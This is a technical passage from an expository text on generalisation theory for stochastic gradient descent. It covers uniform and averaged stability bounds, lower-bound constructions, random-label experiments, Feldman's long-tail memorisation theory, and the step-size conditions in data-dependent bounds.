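With c = 0.1 the first step has an ordinary size, and the bound reaches 0.98 after one epoch. By then the step sizes add up to 1.2, the same as twelve steps of size 0.1. The bound is small when the network has hardly moved and useless otherwise, with only a narrow range of c in between.

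If this network's loss were convex with the same L, the bound would be much tighter, but still not tight enough. It would reach 1 once the step sizes added up to n/(2L²) = 4.8, which takes 48 steps of size 0.1.

None of these figures is a guarantee, because L and β must hold for every example at every parameter setting, and Kuzborskij and Lampert tracked maxima only along their own runs. Those maxima cannot exceed the true constants, so the true constants would give bounds at least as large as those in the table. The measured constants also depend on the step size, as the end of this section explains, so a run with c = 0.1 would probably have given different ones. The theorem further assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but the usual training loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, has no upper limit.

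### Losses that are as unstable as the theorems allow

To test whether a better proof could give a smaller bound from the same assumptions, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed smooth losses on which SGD really is unstable.

Their convex construction uses the loss ½wᵀAw − y⟨x, w⟩, where x is the input, y the label and A a matrix with no negative curvature. In one direction, v, the quadratic part is completely flat. The inputs of all the shared examples are perpendicular to v, so steps on them never move the parameters along v. The differing example has input v in one training set and −v in the other, with y = ½ in both. Each step on it pushes the twin runs exactly α_t further apart along v, and nothing ever pulls them back. After T steps the expected divergence is therefore (1/n) Σ_t α_t. Far from the origin, where SGD never goes in this example, they replace the quadratic with a function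 that has bounded slope, which keeps the loss Lipschitz. The result is

ε ≥ (L/(2n)) Σ_t α_t,

which grows with the step sizes and shrinks with n exactly as the upper bound does.

The upper bound is exact, including its constant, for the linear loss zLw, the counterexample from the previous section. Each use of the differing example moves the two runs a further 2Lα_t apart, which adds 2L²α_t to the difference between their losses at a test point. Hence ε = (2L²/n) Σ_t α_t, which equals the upper bound, so no proof that assumes only convexity, smoothness and a Lipschitz constant can improve on it, even by a factor of 2.

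For strongly convex losses, Zhang and colleagues prove ε ≥ 1/(16γn) using a quadratic that curves least in the direction in which the differing examples disagree. This matches the 1/(γn) rate of the upper bound.

Their non-convex construction is the same quadratic with curvature −β along v instead of zero. The runs now sit on a hilltop in that direction, and every shared step multiplies the distance between them by 1 + α_tβ. For a constant step size they obtain

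ε ≥ exp(aT/2)/n²,

where a is a small constant set by the step size and the curvature. With a = 0.1 and n = 60,000 this passes 1 after 441 steps. The proof counts only the runs that use the differing example at the very first step and ignores all the others. On a hilltop the recursion holds with equality, so the expected divergence really grows like (1 + αβ)^T/n, at the same rate as the upper bound.

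Zhang and colleagues thought that the 2016 theorem could be improved for shrinking steps. For steps of about a/(βt), with a below 0.1 and T > n, they prove that ε can be at least T^a/(6n^{1+a}). They also give upper bounds of the same form, which are 2L²T^a/n^{1+a} if SGD cycles through a random ordering and 16 log(n) L²T^a/n^{1+a} if it picks examples independently.

The lower bound is correct but small. With a = 0.1, n = 60,000 and 100 epochs, it is about 0.000004, so it doesn't make any guarantee vacuous. The linear loss contradicts both the upper bound for random orderings and the 2022 version. The hilltop also conflicts with the upper bounds, because its expected divergence is of order T^a/n, which is n^a times larger than the claimed rate. The largest contributions to that divergence come from runs that use the differing example in the first few steps.

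### Whether the lower bounds depend on unbounded losses

A lower bound on ε is not a lower bound on the generalisation gap, and still less on how badly the model performs. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, point this out and bound the excess risk directly. (Excess risk is the model's expected loss on new data minus the lowest that any allowed parameters achieve.) For smooth convex losses they construct problems where it is at least of order

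1/(αT) + αT/n.

The first term is what remains to be learned and falls with training. The second grows with training, because the average gradient over n examples is off by about 1/√n by chance, and SGD follows this error at every step. The sum matches the upper bound that follows from Hardt and colleagues' theorem. The sum is lowest, at 1/√n, when αT = √n, and training further makes the model worse.

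This result holds when no single parameter setting is best for every example. If one is, as for a model that can interpolate, known upper bounds have the term αT/n² instead of αT/n, and the 2023 lower bound doesn't grow with training when αT is larger than n. Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the upper bounds are too pessimistic there, and support this with proofs for one-dimensional problems and linear regression.

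Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, object that such constructions allow unbounded loss values. If the loss is unbounded, a rare data point can dominate the average, and even estimating the loss of one fixed model from a sample becomes intractable. Such a construction would then show that the problem is hard rather than that SGD is at fault. They direct this objection at the 2023 paper and one other, but the quadratic and linear functions in the 2021 constructions are also unbounded.

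For the convex bound, the objection matters little. Consider a model with one parameter for each possible input. The inputs are N perpendicular vectors of length 1, all equally likely, with N so large that the same one is unlikely to come up twice. The loss is 1 − ⟨x, w⟩, which is convex, smooth and Lipschitz with L = 1, and SGD starts at w = 0 with α = 0.1. A step on one example lowers the loss on that example by 0.1 and leaves the loss on every other input unchanged. After E epochs, for E up to ten, the training loss is 1 − 0.1E and the loss on a new example is still 1. The generalisation gap is therefore 0.1E, half the stability bound of 0.2E. The loss on every possible input stays between 0 and 1 throughout, so the bound becomes vacuous at the fifth epoch, when it reaches 1. The gap is 0.5 at that point and reaches 1 at the tenth epoch.

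The parameters do move far in this example. After ten epochs they are √n from where they started, which is about 245 for 60,000 examples. Vansover-Hager and colleagues confine the parameters to a ball of fixed radius, where a linear loss cannot have an expected gap above order 1/√n. They leave open the risk of SGD over several epochs for smooth convex losses on such a ball. Their objection is therefore relevant to theorems about bounded regions, but the standard stability bound for convex losses does not assume a bounded region, and in practice people do not train networks inside a ball of radius 1.

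The objection does apply to non-convex losses. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, ε can never exceed the chance that SGD has used the differing example, so it cannot grow exponentially. But ε can come arbitrarily close to that limit for a bounded loss. Let w be a single parameter that starts at 0. On every shared example the loss is (1 + cos πw)/2, which has a maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. On the differing example the loss is (1 − sin(πw/2))/2 in one training set, which pulls w towards 1, and (1 + sin(πw/2))/2 in the other, which pulls w towards −1. All these losses lie between 0 and 1 and are smooth and Lipschitz.

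Both runs stay at 0 until SGD uses the differing example, because the shared examples have zero gradient there. With α = 0.1, the first use moves the runs to 0.08 and −0.08, and ten shared steps later each is within 0.03 of the bottom of its own valley. If we test both on the first version of the differing example, one has a loss of almost 0 and the other of almost 1. So ε is close to the probability that SGD used the example at least ten steps before the end, which for any large n is 0.63 after one epoch and 0.99 after five. Capping the loss stops the bound from exploding within a few dozen steps, but the bound is still useless after a few epochs.

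The same hill shows that, for shrinking steps and bounded, smooth, Lipschitz losses, a better proof could improve the bound's constants but not its dependence on T and n. With steps c/t, if the runs first use the differing example at step t, they separate by about c/t, and later steps multiply the separation by about (T/t)^{βc} until the runs reach their valleys. They have time to do so if the first use comes before about step T^{βc/(βc+1)}. The chance of such an early use is about T^{βc/(βc+1)}/n, which is the rate in Hardt and colleagues' theorem.

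This example is unrealistic, since all but one of the training points are identical and SGD starts exactly on top of the hill. It still counts under uniform stability, because ε is a maximum over all training sets. Getting a smaller bound requires further assumptions about the data, the network or the path that SGD takes.

### Losses with kinks

The theorems so far assume a finite β, which a loss with kinks does not have. For convex losses *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* works out the price. When the twin runs step on a shared example, their gradients g and g′ can differ by up to 2L however close the runs are. Convexity still ensures that the difference doesn't point in a direction that drives the runs apart. Writing d for the vector between them,

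‖d − α(g − g′)‖² = ‖d‖² − 2α⟨g − g′, d⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖² ≤ ‖d‖² + 4α²L².

The squared distance can therefore grow by 4α²L² at every shared step, and after T steps the distance can reach 2αL√T. In the smooth case, shared steps do not increase the distance.

For SGD that picks examples independently, with L = 1 and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1, the full bound on the expected divergence is

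min(1, T/n) · 4α√T + 4αT/n.

The second term is the familiar one, up to a constant. The first is new, and it doesn't shrink with n once training has lasted an epoch. At α = 1/√n, the textbook step size for a single pass, the first term equals 4 after one epoch. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is vacuous.

A better proof cannot remove the new term, because the paper gives a matching lower bound. The lower bound uses a loss that is the maximum of several linear functions, plus a slight tilt that comes only from the differing training example. The run without the tilt stays at the origin. The tilt moves the other run off the kink, and from then on each step it takes is perpendicular to its current position. By Pythagoras' theorem, T such steps of length α carry it a distance of α√T. The steps need enough separate directions, so the number of parameters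 must be at least the smaller of T and 1/α², which holds for an overparameterised model.

Taking many tiny steps still gives a useful guarantee. Up to constants, α = n^{−3/2} and T = n² bring both terms down to 1/√n and also give a small training loss. For 60,000 examples, that means a step size of 0.00000007 for 60,000 epochs. At more normal settings, the instability can cause bad overfitting, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that for kinked convex losses a second epoch can be enough.

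Rounding updates to a grid ruins the uniform stability of full-batch gradient descent and can also weaken that of SGD. For smooth convex losses, Shin and Park show that ε still grows like T/n when the model has one parameter. With two or more, it can grow like T²/n, because rounding each coordinate separately can push the two runs apart even when both use the same example.

### Step size and curvature in practice

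The convex theorem also requires α ≤ 2/β. With the β of 1,692 from the MNIST network, this would limit the step size to 0.0012, about 85 times smaller than 0.1. Practitioners cannot simply choose a step size within this limit, because in networks the curvature adjusts to the step size.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports this for full-batch gradient descent. The experiments tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, for three architectures at a range of step sizes. In each case the sharpness rose during training to 2/α and then hovered at or just above that value, so it rose further when the step size was smaller.

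On a quadratic loss, training would diverge at a sharpness above 2/α, because each step would overshoot the minimum further than the last. The loss of a network is not quadratic, and training does not diverge in this way. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the loss usually oscillates but falls in the long run, and that the sharpness ends up just below 2/α. They built a simple function that behaves in the same way and proved, for a large region around its minima, why the final sharpness is so close to 2/α.

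If β is at least 2/α, the non-convex expansion factor 1 + αβ is at least 3 at any step size in that range. With L = 1 and n = 60,000, the bound from the plain recursion then passes 1 by the 13th step for α = 0.1 and by the 15th for α = 0.01. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten delays this by only two steps, because the curvature rises as the step size falls. Later measurements show that real twin runs drift apart far more slowly than a factor of 3 per step, so the worst-case factor describes most steps poorly.

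In small-batch SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, and larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. That doesn't restore the condition, because β limits the curvature of the loss on each example, while the sharpness measures only the curvature of the average loss. In linear regression with 60,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1 and the loss ½(⟨x, w⟩ − y)², each example's loss has a curvature of 1 along its own input, while the average loss has a curvature of 1/60,000. A step size of 3 looks safe judging by the sharpness, but a single-example step of that size doubles the distance between the twin runs along that example's input.

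## Why a bound that ignores the data cannot explain networks that fit random labels

The worst cases in the previous section were artificial, but a bound that ignores the data cannot be small even if it is tailored to SGD on ordinary networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by training standard image classifiers after replacing every label with a random one. Hardt and Recht, two of its five authors, had also proved the stability theorem for SGD.

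### The experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with 512 units per hidden layer. Each image received a random class that stayed fixed throughout training, and the training settings were the same as for the true labels. The table gives percentage accuracies for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

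| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new images, so test accuracy stays at 10%, the same as random guessing. The networks still fitted them, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They also fitted images of pure noise. When only some labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network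 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy.

The generalisation gap of the small Inception network is therefore 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. An explanation of the first figure based only on the architecture, number of parameters and step sizes would apply equally to the second, so it must be wrong.

### What the experiment means for uniform stability

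Uniform stability is a maximum over all training sets, so its value does not depend on the labels in any particular one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it cannot be used to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

The swap argument bounds the expected gap by ε for every data distribution, including one that pairs CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The gap there is 0.90, so ε is at least about 0.90 for this training procedure. The same ε is also the bound for the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. A better proof can't lower it, because any bound that holds for every distribution must be at least as large as the gap on random labels.

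### Changing one label

For training that always interpolates, we can raise 0.90 to 1. Let S be a training set that contains a certain image once, labelled "cat", and let S′ be the same set with that image labelled "truck". The two sets are neighbouring. Training fits both, so the model from S predicts "cat" for the image and the model from S′ predicts "truck". If we test both models on the image with the label "cat", the first has a 0–1 loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1, so ε = 1.

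The argument needs only one such pair. S could be CIFAR-10 and S′ a copy with one wrong label. If training fits the changed image with probability q under either label, the same comparison gives ε ≥ 2q − 1. The argument can therefore also apply to networks that fail to fit random labels. With weight decay, the small AlexNet fitted the true labels perfectly but failed to converge on random ones, so it showed no large random-label gap. Its ε is still large if it can fit a single wrong label.

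The 0–1 loss gives ε = 1 for any deterministic classifier that learns from its data. Averaging over random seeds doesn't lower ε when every seed produces a model that fits, and a loss that changes gradually doesn't help if the network fits with confidence. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and each model gives its own training label a probability of at least 99%. The model from S then has a loss of at most 0.01 on the cat image, while the model from S′ has a loss of at least 4.6. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, twin runs on these two sets must also end at least 4.59/L apart on average, so bounds based on parameter divergence fail too.

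A training procedure that interpolates cannot have a non-vacuous uniform stability bound, whatever its step sizes or architecture. The heavily penalised linear classifier in the previous section could have a small bound because it cannot fit even one wrong label with confidence.

A bound can still average stability over the data. If training on an example lowers the loss on it by 1 for one example in a thousand and by 0 for the rest, the swap identity gives a gap of 0.001, although ε is 1. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that an interpolating algorithm has no non-trivial uniform stability but may still be stable on average. However, no valid averaged bound for the small Inception network can be below its actual gap of 0.14.

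### Stopping before interpolation

A stability bound can still be vacuous when training leaves some examples unfitted. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 reached only 91.18% training accuracy on randomly labelled ImageNet, but its test accuracy was 0.09%. The generalisation gap was therefore 0.91, so ε is at least that large. The problem arises when a network can fit arbitrary labels on most examples, even if it can't fit them all.

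ε can be small only if training stops while random labels are still mostly unfitted. Such a window exists on CIFAR-10, where the training loss took longer to start falling with random labels than with true ones, and then fell quickly. A run that stops inside the window has a small gap on random labels, so the experiment no longer rules out a small ε. That does not prove ε is small, because some other training set could be worse than a randomly labelled one, and theorems about stopping before a network fits noise need further assumptions.

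Stopping early may or may not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and ended at 59.80%, so stopping earlier could have helped. This difference somewhat overstates the possible gain, because the peak was chosen using the test set. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw no potential benefit from early stopping.

### Why fitting rare examples can help

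Feldman argues that algorithms that do not memorise lose accuracy on many natural data sets, so a good algorithm may need to interpolate even if this makes training unstable.

Feldman defines the memorisation of example i in a training set S as the probability that a model trained on S predicts the example's label correctly, minus that probability when the model is trained on S without example i. The average of this difference over examples and training sets equals the expected generalisation gap.

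His model divides the data into subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few are common and very many are rare, forming a "long tail". Some rare subpopulations contribute exactly one example to the training set. If the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, learning that example improves predictions on similar new ones and lowers the test error by about 1/n. If the example is an outlier, learning it gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from a single example which case it faces, so it has to fit both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

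In the simplest version each subpopulation is a single point, and the learner cannot guess a point's label without having seen it. The theorem then states that

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons predicted wrongly),

where a singleton is a point that occurs once in the training set. With α for the frequency of a point,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^{n−1}] / E[α(1 − α)^{n−1}],

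which is the frequency one should expect a point to have after seeing it exactly once.

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 points and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common point having frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its test error. With ten balanced classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

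A learner that guesses on singletons and fits everything else has a training error of about 15%, because a tenth of its guesses are right, and a test error of about 22%, so its gap is 7 points. A learner that fits everything has no training error and a test error of 15%, so its gap is 15 points. The second learner is less stable and has about twice the gap, but its test error is lower. Even a perfectly tight stability bound would therefore rank the two learners in the wrong order unless the training error were added to it.

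Fitting a singleton's label is worthwhile if that label is more likely to be correct than any other, even if it turns out to be wrong. When the training set contains many similar examples, a learner can identify a wrong label from the others, and fitting it can do harm. Realistic images don't repeat exactly, so Feldman assumes that a prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the rest. He proves this for linear classifiers when the subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated, and considers it likely for deep networks.

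As evidence he cites differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. In one comparison, privately trained models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while the same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not account for all of the gap. However, the private models erred mainly on atypical images and outliers, as the theory predicts.

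Experiments published by Arpit and colleagues in 2017 seem to contradict this. Some kinds of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on their accuracy with true ones. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted the true training set nearly perfectly, so they had not stopped memorising. In the two exceptions, the ability to fit random labels was correlated with test accuracy.

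### Measuring memorisation

Computing memorisation directly from Feldman's definition would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates it with far fewer. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. Any given image was therefore in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of the other 1,200, and the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups estimates its memorisation. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image influences each test image. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks.

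Some atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled images had scores close to 1. Removing any one of them from the training set changes the expected 0–1 loss on it by nearly the maximum, so ε is close to 1 in the version of uniform stability that deletes an example, even on ordinary data with its original labels. Sizeable scores were not especially rare. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3, and removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

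Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail theory by checking whether single memorised images help with particular test images. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 35 pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images involved, 774 depended on just one training image.

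They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and trained again. Over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for almost all of the overall drop. So memorising the removed images had helped almost only on the test images they resembled.

Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are an artefact of data collection. More than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs looked very similar but were not from the same set. The experiment also did not show a use for most of the 18,099 memorised images, partly because the test set was small. If a subpopulation has a frequency of 1/50,000, the chance that 10,000 test images include any member of it is only about 18%.

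Later work partly supports the theory. Brown and colleagues proved that for certain natural distributions, a near-optimal learner must memorise a large fraction of its data, including information irrelevant to the task (summarised in *Datamodels*, 2022). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps because models can combine the rare features they have memorised.

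A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical data sets. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how accurately a network can predict random labels for CIFAR-100 images. These accuracies do not correlate with Feldman's scores, which the paper takes as support for the view that reducing memorisation and improving generalisation are not directly coupled. But the two measures differ, because Feldman's score depends on whether the rest of the data predicts an image's label, which it never does when labels are random.

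### A notion of stability that depends on the data

In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) concede that their own uniform stability approach cannot explain why large deep networks generalise, because changing the labels leaves uniform stability unchanged. They think a weaker notion of stability that depends on the data might still work. Their evidence is an experiment with two AlexNet models trained on ImageNet sets that differ in one example, in which the distance between the models' parameters grew sublinearly with training time. This experiment covers one ordinary pair of training sets, whereas uniform stability must also hold for the worst pair.

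The average in the swap identity depends on the data, but bounding it is the original problem, so a useful notion of stability has to lie between that average and uniform stability. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, report that some data-dependent stability bounds rise as more labels are corrupted. They also report that most stability bounds grow with training time, while the actual error usually does not.

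Two papers study when interpolating models are stable. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) considers networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. If such a network contains a stable sub-network, a following layer with a low-rank weight matrix preserves that stability, but later layers without one can destroy it. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) tracks changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and separates cases where stability explains generalisation from cases where it provably cannot.

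*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that if an algorithm learns well enough in the overparameterised setting, no generalisation bound for it, even one that uses the data, is tight for every data distribution. A tight bound for such an algorithm therefore needs assumptions about the distribution that nobody can fully check from the training set alone.

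## Bounds that average over the data

Uniform stability takes the worst case over the training set, the replaced example and the test point. The exact identity behind the swap argument averages over all three, and its test point is always the replaced example. Averaged notions of stability lie between these two. They can be small for a network trained on true labels and large for the same network trained on random labels, so the random-label experiment does not rule out bounds based on them.

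### Which worst cases can go

The table lists the main notions from strongest to weakest. The order of the last two assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, so a small distance between parameters implies a small difference in loss.

| Notion | Worst case over | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | training set, replaced example, test point | nothing |
| Pointwise uniform stability | training set and test point, with a separate limit for each example | the n examples |
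| Locally elastic stability | the other n − 1 training examples | test point |
| On-average model stability | test point, through the distance between parameters | training set, replaced example |
| On-average stability | nothing | all three |

Averaging over the data can make a stability notion too weak to bound the generalisation gap. Hypothesis stability removes one training example and averages the change in loss at a fresh test point. The k-nearest-neighbour rule has excellent hypothesis stability, because removing one training point rarely changes its prediction at a fresh point. But with k = 1 it also fits every training label, so on random labels with ten classes its generalisation gap is 0.9. A useful notion therefore has to cover the loss on the removed or replaced example itself. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2020) states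 that hypothesis stability bounds the gap, but the nearest-neighbour rule is a counterexample. The paper does point out that error stability, which measures only the change in average test loss, is too weak.

### Averaging over test points

Deng and colleagues started from measurements on CIFAR-10. Removing one image of a plane from the training set changed the loss on test planes about seven times as much as the loss on test cats. Uniform stability would use the largest change for every pair of images. Locally elastic stability lets the limit depend on the pair:

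|f(A(S); z) − f(A(S without z_i); z)| ≤ b(z_i, z)/n.

Let B be the average of b(z_i, z) over test points z, for whichever removed example makes it largest, and let M be the largest possible loss. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − p,

gap ≤ 2B/n + 2(2B + η + M) √(2 ln(2/p)/n).

The analyst chooses η > 0, and a smaller η requires more data. The bound holds with high probability for a single training set, although it depends on an average.

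For an 18-layer network, the largest change in loss was 3.05, while the average change for the most influential example was 0.02. Both figures are estimated from gradients and curvature, treating only the last layer as trained. Multiplied by n = 50,000, they give a worst case of b = 152,500 and B = 1,000. At 99% confidence, the 2002 theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff gives a bound of about 4,100 and the new theorem gives at least 58. The improvement is large, but both bounds are vacuous. The new theorem's sufficient condition on n also requires at least 1.5 million examples if η = 1,000, which is thirty times the size of CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

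A more basic obstacle is the theorem's assumption that b stays bounded as n grows, which means that removing one example changes any loss by at most a constant over n. This is plausible for a regularised last layer on fixed features, but it fails for interpolating networks, which can memorise. If such a network fits a wrong label, removing that example changes the loss on it by about 1, however large n is.

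Fan and Lei (2024), in *High-probability generalization bounds for pointwise uniformly stable algorithms*, relax uniform stability in another way, by bounding the sensitivity to each training example separately. This can help when a few examples matter far more than the rest. It does not help with memorisation if the bounds must hold for every training set, because a network that can fit any label on any example then has a bound near 1 for every example.

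### Starting from a good point

Kuzborskij and Lampert average over everything. Let S^(i) be the training set S with a fresh example z in place of z_i. An algorithm is ε-on-average stable if

max_i E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S^(i)); z) ] ≤ ε,

where the expectation covers S, z and the algorithm's random choices. SGD in a random order treats all positions in the training set alike, so the expectation is the same for every i and equals the expected generalisation gap. The definition itself loses nothing. Any looseness comes from the proof that bounds it.

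That proof again follows twin runs, but it tightens the bound in two places, one of which is the burn-in period. If SGD samples the differing example in the first t_0 steps, Hardt and colleagues bound the difference in loss by the maximum loss, 1. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace the 1 with r, the expected test loss of the trained model. They can do so because the loss is never negative and the step at which SGD first samples that example does not depend on the data. The burn-in term falls from t_0/n to r·t_0/n.

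For convex losses they also replace L, in the kicks, with the lengths of the gradients that SGD actually meets. A descent argument limits these lengths. Each step lowers the test loss by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, apart from noise, and the total fall cannot exceed R(w_1) − R*, where w_1 is the starting point and R* the lowest achievable test loss. A run that starts near the optimum therefore meets mostly short gradients. With step sizes c/√t ≤ 1/β the result is

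ε = O( √(c(R(w_1) − R*)) · T^{1/4}/n + cσ√T/n ),

where σ² limits the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. If σ is large, the second term dominates and the rate is the same as for uniform stability. For 60,000 steps, √T is about 16 times T^{1/4}, so a good starting point helps only when the noise is small.

The descent argument requires each gradient to be an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, which holds only if SGD has not used the example before. The theorems therefore assume at most one pass over the data, T ≤ n.

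### Replacing β with the curvature at the start

For non-convex losses, β matters more than L, because it sits in the exponent. Kuzborskij and Lampert assume that the curvature itself changes at a limited rate ρ as the parameters move. The curvature that the twin runs meet at step t is then at most the curvature at w_1 plus ρ times the distance they have travelled, and the descent argument bounds that distance. For a loss between 0 and 1 and step sizes c/t, they obtain

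ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(cγ))/n] · (2cL²)^{1/(1+cγ)} · (rT)^{cγ/(1+cγ)}.

This is nearly the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, with γ in place of β and an extra factor r beside T. In this formula γ is a measure of curvature and not the strong convexity constant. Up to constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of β and

E‖∇²f(w_1; z)‖ + ρ( cσ + √(c(R(w_1) − R*)) ),

which is the expected curvature at the starting point plus a correction for the distance travelled.

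With the measured L and β of the MNIST network and c = 0.001, the uniform bound after one epoch was 0.068. It would fall to 0.005 if γ were a tenth of β, or to 0.010 if the test loss were 0.05, even with γ = β. A network trained on random labels would have a much larger r, so the bound can distinguish it from one trained on true labels. If the training loss vanishes within one pass, the expected gap is of order 1/n instead of n^{−1/(1+cγ)}.

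The theorem also suggests starting from whichever of several pretrained networks has the lowest loss and curvature on the new task. The starting point must not depend on the training examples that the bound covers.

### The MNIST experiment and the step-size condition

Kuzborskij and Lampert compared the two bounds on the MNIST network described earlier. They estimated the expected curvature at the starting point and used validation loss in place of test loss. They also computed the bound for seven warm starts, runs that begin from a partly trained network, with starting points 200 steps apart. The data-dependent bound was roughly ten times tighter than the uniform one, and the warm starts tightened it further. They suspect this is because validation loss was lower at those points.

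The plotted curve is not a guarantee, because the theorem requires

c ≤ min{ 1/β, 1/(4(2β ln T)²) }.

For β = 1692.28 and T = 60,000, the second limit is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof in the appendix uses 1/(2(2β ln T)²), which gives a limit of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The experiment used 10⁻³, which is millions of times larger than either limit and also above 1/β ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

The condition arises because the proof has to average the product of all the expansion factors when it unrolls the recursion, and that average can far exceed the product of the averages. Suppose that one training set in a thousand doubles the distance between twin runs at every step, while the others leave it unchanged. The average factor per step is 1.001, which compounds to only 1.02 after 20 steps, but the average distance grows by a factor of about 1,050, almost all of it from the rare training set. Kuzborskij and Lampert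 control such rare cases with a concentration inequality that holds only if the total expansion is tiny in every case.

The theorem's condition leaves it almost nothing to improve. Under that condition, βc ln T is at most 1/(16β ln T), so whenever β ln T is at least 1, the worst-case expansion T^{βc} is at most e^{1/16}, or about 1.06. For the MNIST network it is 1.000003, so using γ instead of β in the proof makes no difference. The parameters also barely move during training. With c at the theorem's limit, they can move at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in an epoch, even if every gradient has the maximum length.

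The hidden constants also affect the bound. The exponent contains 2cγ in the appendix but cγ in the theorem, which absorbs the factor of 2 into the definition of γ. With γ = β and r = 1, that factor raises the one-epoch bound from 0.068 to 0.19, above the uniform bound. The correction for distance travelled is substantial at the experiment's step sizes. With the appendix's constants, a starting loss 1 above the optimum adds about 840 to γ, or about half of β, before any noise is included.

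Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the rate. Their 2021 paper states that SGD in a random order satisfies

ε ≤ L²T^{γc}/(γn^{1+γc}),

with an extra factor of 16 log n for SGD that picks examples independently. The proofs start from Kuzborskij and Lampert's lemma about γ, so they inherit the step-size condition and the restriction to one pass. They also reuse the argument from the uniform case that the linear loss contradicted. The improved rate is therefore unproved.

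For linear models, the same paper has a result that does not depend on T. In linear regression no single example's loss is strongly convex, but the average loss can curve in every direction that the data span. If that average curvature is at least ξ, the inputs have length at most R and the loss curves by at least κ as a function of the prediction, then

ε ≤ 16L²R²/(ξκn),

where L now limits the slope of the loss in the prediction. The theorem needs only a very weak penalty on the parameters, of order κ/n⁴. But the step size has to shrink in proportion to the penalty. At n = 60,000 the weakest penalty would force it below 10⁻¹⁹, and training would hardly begin.

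The theorem also places a condition on the data. Zhang and colleagues show that ξ = 1/5 works for standard Gaussian inputs with d coordinates, provided n ≥ 2d. Such inputs have squared length around d, so with L = κ = 1 the bound is at least about 80d/n. With 60,000 examples, it reaches 1 by about 750 parameters. An overparameterised model has more parameters than examples, so the proposition does not cover it.

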